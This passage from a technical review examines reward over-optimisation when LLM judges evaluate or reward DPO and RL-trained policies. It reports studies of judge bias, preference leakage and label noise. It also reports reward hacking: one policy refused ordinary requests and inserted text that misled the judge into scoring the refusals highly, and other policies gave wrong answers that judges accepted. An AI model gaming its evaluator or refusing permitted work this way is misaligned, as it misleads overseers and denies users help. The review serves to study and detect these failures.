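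These results are compatible if much of the bias comes from familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so one selection's wording couldn't be more familiar to a judge than another's.

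If familiarity is the cause, the bias could change as the policy's wording changes. A Qwen policy with a Qwen judge would start with an advantage, and might lose it as training moved the policy's wording away from Qwen's usual style. The apparent peak would then come too early. None of these studies followed a policy through training, so this remains a prediction. It is easy to check with an open-weight judge by plotting the average per-token probability the judge gives to the policy's responses at each checkpoint.

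Who wrote the reference answers matters less for the shape of the curve, because those answers don't change during training. A judge that favours reference answers it wrote itself lowers the policy's win rate at every checkpoint.

The judge's prompt should not mention who wrote a response. Chae and colleagues found that a judge rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was described as the judge's own instead of another model's, regardless of who had actually made it.

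Combining several judges can also reduce the bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's image captions. They standardised the scores to remove differences in caption quality and judges' severity, and all 12 models still favoured their own captions. A weighted combination of judges showed less bias than individual judges.

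### When the judge helped make the training data

A policy can also pick up a judge's habits through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set, then had all three large models judge the copies against one another.

Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average from the two judges in the comparison, as a percentage of that average. If the average is 50%, a leakage score of 20% means that the student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other. These are the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, built on Mistral 7B:

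| Judge's connection to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| Taught the model that wrote the answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Close relative of the model that wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| Older relative of the model that wrote the answers | 2.8% |
| Labelled the preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The score was close to zero between the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 students, so the effect was not universal. Where the effect occurred, it grew with the share of synthetic data, and there was no safe threshold.

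The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them to do so is not a useful test. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers did carry distinctive traits. Rewriting the answers to remove those traits helped. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, neutralising the style reduced the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8%.

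The direction of the distortion depends on which stage of training the judge contributed to. If the judge or a related model wrote the examples used to train the reference policy, the policy starts with an advantage that preference training may gradually remove, making the curve peak too early. If it labelled the preference pairs, the policy learns more of the judge's preferences as training proceeds, including its mistakes, and the curve peaks too late. The second situation is common. For example, GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and Khera and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge policies trained on them.

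A study can still legitimately use one model for both labels and final scores if it defines quality as that model's preferences, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Comparing where the peaks fall

To combine these tests into one routine, a researcher can start by plotting three traits against d, below the win-rate curve: average response length, the share of responses that use markdown, and the share that contain hedges. A trait that stays constant is unlikely to have moved the peak. One that changes sharply where the win rate turns is worth investigating, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the turn.

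Besides the regression, the researcher can plot the curve using only pairs of responses with nearly equal lengths. *reWordBench* (2025) used such a filter when comparing two reward models through the responses they led to. It kept pairs that differed by no more than three tokens, which left 100–250 pairs per setting and win rates of 58%, 57% and 52%. The standard error with so few pairs is 3–5 percentage points, so the 52% win rate is compatible with no difference. On a training curve, the prompts that pass the filter also differ between checkpoints. Comparing two checkpoints only on prompts that pass for both avoids this problem but leaves even fewer pairs.

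The researcher then recomputes both curves with a second judge, using the same stored responses in the same order. The second judge should come from a model family that had no part in the policy, the reference answers or the training labels. It also helps if the two judges have different preferences. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, so a peak that appeared at the same point with both would be hard to attribute to length. But both favoured markdown, so their agreement could not rule out an effect of formatting.

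The two curves will probably differ in height, as absolute scores did when Levy and colleagues changed judges. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large, one model's win rate ranged from 28% to 46%, though the ranking of the five models did not change.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied similar checks to finished models, using direct comparisons, length-controlled scores and a second judge. On hard prompts, length control reduced the proposed method's score from 20.4 to 17.3, which was 0.4 points above the closest competing method. A difference that small means little on its own, which is a reason to run several checks.

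Suppose the raw curve peaks at d = 9 with the first judge and d = 7 with the second, but at matched length both peak at d = 7. Then the first judge's preference for length probably explains the later peak. If the peaks still differ at matched length, the researcher can repeat the comparison with the formatting removed.

Some of the disagreement between judges about where the win rate peaks will be noise, because win rates change little near a peak. Resampling the prompts and recalculating the distance between the two peaks each time gives an interval for that distance. If the interval is wide, comparing how far the win rate falls between one early checkpoint and the final one under each judge is more informative. If a clear disagreement remains, the study should report a range for the peak, and any remaining budget for human labels is best spent on checkpoints within that range.

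## What happens when policies are optimised towards a judge

In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 only evaluated the policies, so its preferences did not influence training. But a judge can also label the preference pairs that a policy learns from, or supply the reward by scoring the policy's responses during training. A judge used in either way is a training judge, and the policy may learn to produce responses it prefers without getting any better.

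*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model of a judge's score:

score = gold reward + bias + noise.

A policy can raise its score by improving its responses or by adding more of whatever the judge overrates. When the judge supplies the reward, it scores every new response, and training increases either quality or the overrated features, whichever is easier to increase. When the judge labels a fixed dataset of response pairs, it passes on only the biases that affect its labels for those pairs. When the judge is used only for evaluation, a policy can still drift towards the judge's biases, but only because of the training labels or chance.

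### A judge that labels the training data

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to simulate training on human feedback, so they checked whether it reproduced over-optimisation. Their starting model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions. They compared three sources of labels for such pairs: crowdworkers, the pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0.

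They trained a reward model on each kind of label, then optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. Each source of labels also judged the results, but the pool did so without the random flips.

As the reward model's score increased, the win rate rose and then fell with both human labels and noisy simulated labels. With GPT-4 as both labeller and evaluator, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO had the higher win rate, 55% to 51%.

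Dubois and colleagues suspect that label consistency explains much of the difference. They measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source, and called this the variance.

| Source of training labels | Variance | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Simulated pool, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
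| Simulated pool, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes |

They attribute this to inconsistent labels, which produce a worse reward model and so give the policy more errors to exploit. The pool without flips was part of an additional test that used only best-of-n sampling. In that test, adding random flips to GPT-4's labels also seemed to produce a decline. Most of the effect therefore came from random noise, and variety among the annotators was not enough to cause it.

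This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' conclusion that independent noise in a proxy's score could not make gold reward fall, because noise in the labels works differently. The reward model learns from a limited number of labels, so chance errors in them become fixed mistakes in its scores, which a policy can exploit. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the margin of every preference they show, so a 70–30 preference looks like 60–40. Measuring the halved margin equally well takes at least four times as many labels, so 10,000 noisy labels carry no more information than 2,500 clean ones. If label noise causes the decline in this way, GPT-4's labels should also lead to a decline when there are fewer of them or when optimisation goes further.

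The researchers chose the 25% rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced a decline, so the match between the simulated and human results is weaker evidence than it looks. Response lengths also moved in opposite directions. With human labels, PPO's responses shortened from an average of 683 characters after 40 steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. In simulation, they grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. The KL penalty was ten times weaker in simulation, which may explain some of the difference, but the two declines could have different causes.

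GPT-4's consistency did help. When people compared the trained policies with Davinci003, the PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of the time and the one trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%. The starting model won 44%, and a policy trained on human labels won 55%. The standard errors are just under 2 points, so the 7-point advantage of GPT-4's labels over the simulated ones is probably real.

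People judged only one checkpoint from the GPT-4 run, taken after 30 PPO steps, so it is unknown whether they would have seen a decline later in the run, where GPT-4's verdicts showed none. If the judge also supplied the labels, a rising win rate is not good evidence that further training is safe.

### A judge that supplies the reward

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with LLM judges in place of reward models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

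The researchers then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above their average. The gold judge scored the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

The judges that didn't reason produced the familiar decline. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from their training judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The gold score also fell with all four KL penalty weights the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B with a 14-billion-parameter judge. They did not report the same test with reasoning judges.

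With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the study's definition of quality, these policies were not over-optimised. But when the researchers read about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into scoring the refusals highly. The gold judge's instructions already warned against such manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

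The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, which uses different prompts, pairwise comparisons instead of scores, and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, many of them about programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%.

Another Llama policy, trained on the pairwise verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, used similar tricks. It scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets after a correction for style, and 99.2% and 97.2% without it. The correction removed some of the unearned advantage, but the policy still ranked near the top on both sets. Policies based on the other two models did not do as well with GPT-4.1, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

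A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict which outcome that judge would produce. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, multiplied by 100 so that perfect agreement is 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
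| 8B, reasoning but no imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses. The policy can then try responses on the training judge and find ones that fool the gold judge too. In that case, the rising gold scores reflect the similarity of the two judges more than the quality of the responses. The success with GPT-4.1 shows that a judge from outside the experiment shares some of these weaknesses.

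### Judges and correct answers

Mathematics problems with known answers provide a gold measure that doesn't depend on another judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, then repeated the training with a reward for correct answers as a control. The table shows some of the results on 200 held-out problems.

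| Source of reward | Policy | Correct, start → step 150 | Accepted by judge, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
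| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above where it started, and it fell with the weaker judges. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent but contained an ordinary error, such as a wrong sum in the last line.

The control, which rewarded correct answers, helps show how much of this the judges' rewards caused. On a larger test of 500 problems, it raised the bigger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). This policy could therefore improve under the same training recipe, but the judges' rewards produced no clear improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in the control, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve may have had nothing to do with the judges. However, the judges' rewards almost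 certainly caused its falls to 2% and 9%, because its accuracy barely changed in the control.

Wang does not call this over-optimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell. But the figures above are for sampling temperature 0. In the solutions sampled at temperature 1 during training, accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations and then fell, as in a typical over-optimisation curve.

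Wang examined four of these rises and found that they came mostly from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the bigger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points at temperature 1 but by only 3.5 points at temperature 0, which is too little to distinguish from noise. A win rate measured at temperature 1 could rise in the same way, which is another reason to collect a second set of samples at temperature 0.

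Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted about half of them, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Size did not reliably predict the acceptance rate across model families. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 76% of wrong answers and OLMo-2 7B accepted 89%, despite their similar size.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) argues that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In its mathematics experiments, a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit its judge, the weaker Flash Lite. Adding a second model that criticised the policy's answers kept the judge reliable throughout training and raised peak accuracy. Most of Wang's judges were larger than the policies they trained, so a stronger judge doesn't prevent exploitation either.

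### DPO on a judge's verdicts

Models can learn to exploit a judge without reinforcement learning. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems and judge their own answers, then trained them with DPO to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to miss.

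For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou labelled the pairs by correctness as a control, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so DPO itself was not the problem. In a longer experiment of five rounds, the acceptance rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there.

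The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 9 points instead of 74. A task the policy already does well therefore leaves less room for this kind of exploitation. This limit applies to right-or-wrong answers, but not to comparisons of two summaries, where the judge can overrate almost any response.

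### Training judges and held-out judges

A held-out judge can expose exploitation if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses, as one did in an experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to solve mathematics problems, with an extra reward for using varied approaches. A Qwen3.5 judge grouped the correct solutions by approach, and solutions in smaller groups received more of this reward. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the reward, then served as the held-out judge and did the same grouping. The table shows the average number of different approaches each judge found in 16 correct solutions.

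| Policy | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Variety reward, standard | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Variety reward, smoothed | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Variety reward, steeper | 1.71 | 1.49 |

The smoothed reward preserved more variety than training on correctness alone according to the training judge, but less according to the held-out judge. With the standard reward, variety fell by 18% on the training judge's count and 38% on the held-out judge's. The held-out judge found more approaches than the training judge before training and fewer afterwards, so a constant difference in strictness doesn't fully explain the gap.

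Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is right, but there is some reason to trust the held-out judge here, because it agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs of solutions. The experiment measured variety, not the quality of answers, and used only one size of policy, but the same comparison would work for win rates. If the policy's win rate keeps rising under the training judge while falling under the held-out judge, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

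Agreement between the judges is harder to interpret. Zhou gave the trained 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges not used in its training and measured how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3 4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous vote of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

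Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, including the Llama judge, which gave the least misleading result. A researcher who used Gemma as the held-out judge would have seen its approval rate rise too and might have taken this as confirmation of real progress.

Acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This works for problems with a definite answer, but a judge that wrote its own summary first would still have to decide which of two different summaries is better.

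### Which of the judge's errors a policy learns

Some judge errors spread to new questions much more than others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges' verdicts as the reward. On the training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the policy had mostly memorised the judge's mistakes on individual questions.

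Judge errors that affected a whole category of questions had a much larger effect. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training with this judge, the Llama 3.1 8B policy refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before training. A majority vote of five judges caused the same kind of loss because the judges shared the error. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, and an average win rate could easily miss it too. The effect of rewarding long answers also carried over to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

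A weakness in the judge affects training only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. At 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 95% of the time earns about 0.7.

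To test the prediction, the study first fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 policy to produce 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer at known rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest product of judge error rate and policy frequency came first. Ranking the patterns by error rate alone gave the right one in six of these runs, and ranking them by frequency alone did so in two.

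The prediction covers only the first pattern, and in some runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often later took over. Exploitation also depended on planted patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained one of the patterns, and runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Longer training can uncover strategies that nobody planted, as it did for the policies of Liu and colleagues.

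### How much of this applies to offline DPO studies

In all the reinforcement-learning experiments, the training judge or a reward model scored the policy's new responses. Offline DPO on human labels has no such feedback, so it can't search for responses that the judge overrates. DPO can move probability to responses outside its data, and the judge may overrate some of these by chance, but nothing in the loss favours them. Exploiting the judge would also raise the win rate, so it can't explain the late declines that Rafailov and colleagues found.

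A more realistic risk for these studies is that the labellers and the judge share a bias. Dubois and colleagues found that people chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time and their simulated annotators 64%. For responses with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. A policy trained on human labels can learn these preferences and be rewarded for them by a judge that shares them.

The finding about noisy labels may also apply to DPO, which fits its implicit reward to the same kind of data as a reward model. But AlpacaFarm's comparison covered only methods with an explicit reward model, and its single DPO result is from a policy trained in simulation. A direct test would be to train DPO twice on the same response pairs, once with a judge's labels and once with a quarter of those labels flipped. If the win rate falls earlier in the run with flipped labels, noise accounts for at least part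 of the decline. A third run with human labels would show whether their effect is closer to that of the clean labels or the noisy ones.

An offline study loses some of its protection when a judge supplies the labels. The first round of Zhou's procedure is close to this case, since it trains on judged samples from the starting policy. Online DPO is riskier because each round trains the policy on its own latest responses, as labelled by the judge.

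A judge used only for evaluation can still influence the result if the researcher uses its win rate to choose the penalty coefficient, the learning rate and the checkpoint, because the choice will favour policies that the judge overrates. This effect is much weaker than in training, since there are perhaps a few hundred candidates, and it is easy to avoid by choosing with one judge and reporting the win rate from another. The researcher should also read a sample of responses from the checkpoint with the highest win rate. Liu and colleagues discovered what their best-scoring policy was doing by reading its responses, after both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had rated them highly.

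## Alternatives to a judge: constructed gold standards, checkable tasks and people

DPO does not use a reward model, but researchers can still train one for evaluation on the same preference pairs, so the lack of a gold reward is often a choice. Instead of relying on a judge, they can build a gold standard, choose tasks with exact answers, or pay people to compare the responses.

### Building a gold standard

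The experiment by Gao and colleagues needs only one change to work for DPO. The researcher trains a large model on human comparisons and uses it to relabel the response pairs, then trains the policy directly on the new labels instead of training a proxy reward model first. Because the large model also scores the policy, a decline in the score can't be caused by labellers and judge having different preferences.

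Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used this design on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Their gold standard was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. The choices of such a model need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they can have position bias. The researchers randomised the order of the responses during its training, but some bias remained, and they found that online training could easily exploit it. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders and gave the win to the response that had the higher probability of being better when it came first.

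The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with the IPO loss. Offline policies were trained on the relabelled pairs. For online training, a proxy preference model of the same size was trained on those pairs and then labelled new responses as the policy generated them, so both methods started from the same information.

A preference model compares two responses and can't score one alone, so the study still needed an opponent. It used a "golden policy", trained online with the golden preference model. This is a demanding opponent, because every other policy learned from a proxy or a fixed dataset. The study measured each win rate on 2,048 prompts, which gives a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points.

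On all four datasets, the win rate rose then fell as divergence grew, both online and offline. Online policies generally did better at the same divergence and reached higher peaks, especially on summaries and helpfulness. The offline curves pool runs with different learning rates, penalties and training lengths, so differences between runs may account for part of their shape. The online curves are more convincing evidence of a decline during training, because the settings stayed the same throughout. All the prompts came from the training data, so the study did not test how the policies behave on new prompts.

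Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict the win rate as judged by GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4 and the human labellers valued different things. Tang and colleagues used one model for both labels and win rates, and still found little correlation between accuracy and win rate among their offline policies. Those policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly under half correctly but wrote better responses. Ranking accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to response quality even when the same model labels the pairs and judges the responses.

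The golden model can also label new data, which would otherwise require another round of human annotation for each experiment. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained offline policies on them. On most datasets, this closed little of the gap with online training, so the advantage of online training does not come merely from more varied responses. The researchers also had strong online policies write new pairs, which the golden model labelled. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on their starting point, but they improved more when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

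Policies with 3 billion parameters peaked higher than those with 770 million, at about the same divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that the smallest Pythia model declined early because a small policy is also a poor proxy. If that were the whole explanation, the smaller offline policies here should also have peaked earlier. But the two sizes started from different reference policies, so their divergences are not strictly comparable.

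### Reddit summaries with and without GPT-4

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* used a golden reward model to score responses in its dialogue and Reddit summary experiments. In the summary experiment, the model also relabelled the training pairs, as in the design of Gao and colleagues, so this experiment is a useful comparison with the one that used GPT-4.

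| | Rafailov and colleagues | Importance-sampling study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training labels | People | Golden reward model |
| Source of win rates | GPT-4 Turbo | The same golden reward model |
| Policy | Pythia, 1–6.9 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
| Opponent | Human-written summary | Summary the golden model preferred |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Evaluation prompts | 256 | 512, with two responses each |
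| Training length | One epoch | Two epochs |
| Runs per setting | One | Three |
| Peak under a weak penalty | About 25% of the epoch | After 30–40% of the data |

In both studies, weakly penalised DPO runs peaked early and then got worse as their divergence kept growing. In the second study, this happened at β = 0.01, averaged over three seeds, and the labels could not disagree with the scores. That result makes it more likely that much of the decline measured by GPT-4 was real over-optimisation, although it can't show how much.

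The distances at which the curves peak are harder to compare. The second study sampled its summaries at temperature 0.7 and discarded unlikely tokens, so the scored summaries came from a narrower distribution than the one used to compute the KL divergence. Its printed formula for the divergence also inverts a ratio, which is probably a misprint because the formula would give implausibly large values for a policy far from its reference. The peaks also differ in height. The best policies in the second study won about 92% of comparisons, so saturation of the win rate would make any decline look smaller.

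The study's own method multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, relative to the reference policy. A cap keeps a few pairs from dominating. As training lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset, the pairs' weights shrink and the policy learns less from them. Under the weak penalty, the policy stopped at a distance of about d = 5.5, or 30 nats, without the decline seen in ordinary DPO. The researchers compare this to early stopping.

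In the dialogue experiment, policies competed with the preferred responses in the dataset, and both a reward model and an LLM judge scored them.

| Training method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 84.6% | 74.0% |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with extra supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| χPO, a more strongly regularised variant | 81.3% | 67.2% |

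Correcting for length raised the win rate by 2 points according to the reward model and lowered it by 13 according to the judge. Results varied by only about 1 point between seeds, too little to explain the disagreement. The judge may have favoured longer answers, or the reward model may have missed something useful that the correction removed. A researcher using only one of these measures would not have known there was a problem.

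### The size of the dataset

A constructed gold standard also lets researchers vary the amount of preference data, which is hard to do at scale with people. Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or by reweighting a fixed pool of responses.

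Their limit of s√(2K) on the gain in gold reward, where s is the standard deviation of the normally distributed rewards and K the divergence in nats, is only part of the full bound. With M comparisons in the training data, the gain can't exceed

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is find the best relevant response among those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

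The bound implies that extra divergence stops being useful once K reaches about log(1 + 2qM). With the 92,000 Reddit comparisons and q = 1, this threshold is 12.1 nats. Ten times as much data would raise it to 14.4 nats and increase the maximum gain by only 9%. The absolute figures depend on q, which nobody knows for a real dataset, but multiplying a large dataset by ten adds about 2.3 nats whatever q is.

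The experiments tested how peak gold reward changes with M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but the data for the smallest proxy can't distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them, the fit was slightly worse, explaining 95–96% of the variance.

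The study did not fit the position of the peak, and best-of-n sampling with at most 8,192 responses reaches only 8 nats of divergence. The advice to let the divergence budget grow with log M therefore rests mainly on the theory. The study trained reward models but no policies, and it did not test DPO or human preferences.

Even so, the result means that a peak in a win-rate curve depends on the dataset as well as the training method, so a stopping distance from one study may not suit another with far more or less data. The expected changes are also small. If a policy gains 20 points of win rate at its peak, a 9% larger gain would add about 1.8 points, and detecting that would take roughly 6,000 prompts per policy by the planning formula given earlier. Aouad and colleagues could study such differences because their gold model scored over a million responses to the test prompts.

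However, the bound doesn't give a safe limit for DPO, because a DPO policy usually gains far less per nat than the bound allows. It may still be improving at 30 nats even if an ideal policy would have needed only 12.

### The price of a known target

A constructed gold standard is correct by definition, but it may differ from what people want. The golden reward model in the importance-sampling study chose the same response as people in 75.2% of held-out comparisons. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from inconsistent human labels, but some will be the model's errors. A policy that learns to exploit those errors will appear to keep improving by the study's standard. Liu and colleagues' gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave rising scores to a policy that refused ordinary requests.

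Such a study can therefore show that a training method over-optimises a known target and what makes the problem better or worse, but not at what point people would start to dislike the responses. A policy trained on relabelled data also differs from one trained on the original human labels, so its peak is only a rough guide to where training should stop for the other.

A researcher can use an LLM judge instead of a reward model as the gold model, by having the judge relabel the data and then using its win rate as gold. Dubois and colleagues reported a 2023 price of $12 per 1,000 comparisons for their simulated annotators, and at that price relabelling the 92,000 Reddit pairs would cost about $1,100. However, a judge's more consistent labels may produce a smaller decline than human labels would, as they did in those experiments.

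### Tasks with exact answers

If a question has one right answer, a short program can score the policy without a gold model or a judge. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used yes-or-no questions about law to show what happens when training rewards the appearance of expertise. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words but ignored whether the answer was right. The table shows results on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

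| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Accuracy fell by 43 points because the policy mostly stopped giving answers. After training it gave only about 35, of which 65.7% were correct. With so few answers, the 95% interval is 49–79%, so this figure doesn't show that the policy's reasoning improved. On a smaller set of questions, it answered five and got one right.

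Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as the policy learning not to commit to an answer, which they argue is optimal when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. But many of the answers may have been cut off, because the instructions put the answer on the last line and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward still increased with extra words beyond that limit, and by the end of training the average response had reached it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without a test that allows longer responses. They also trained with only one random seed.

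An exact score also needs some interpretation. The researcher should report missing answers separately from wrong ones and check how many responses reach the length limit. The starting policy should also do clearly better than chance. The starting policy here was barely above 50% on the questions it answered, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of legal reasoning.

A check can also miss errors that it does not test for. The study tested whether the citations in the policy's responses had a plausible form. On the smaller set of questions, all 12 case names that the program found passed, although several did not exactly match the names of real cases. The program may have shortened some of these from correct names. Determining which cases existed would require searching a case database.

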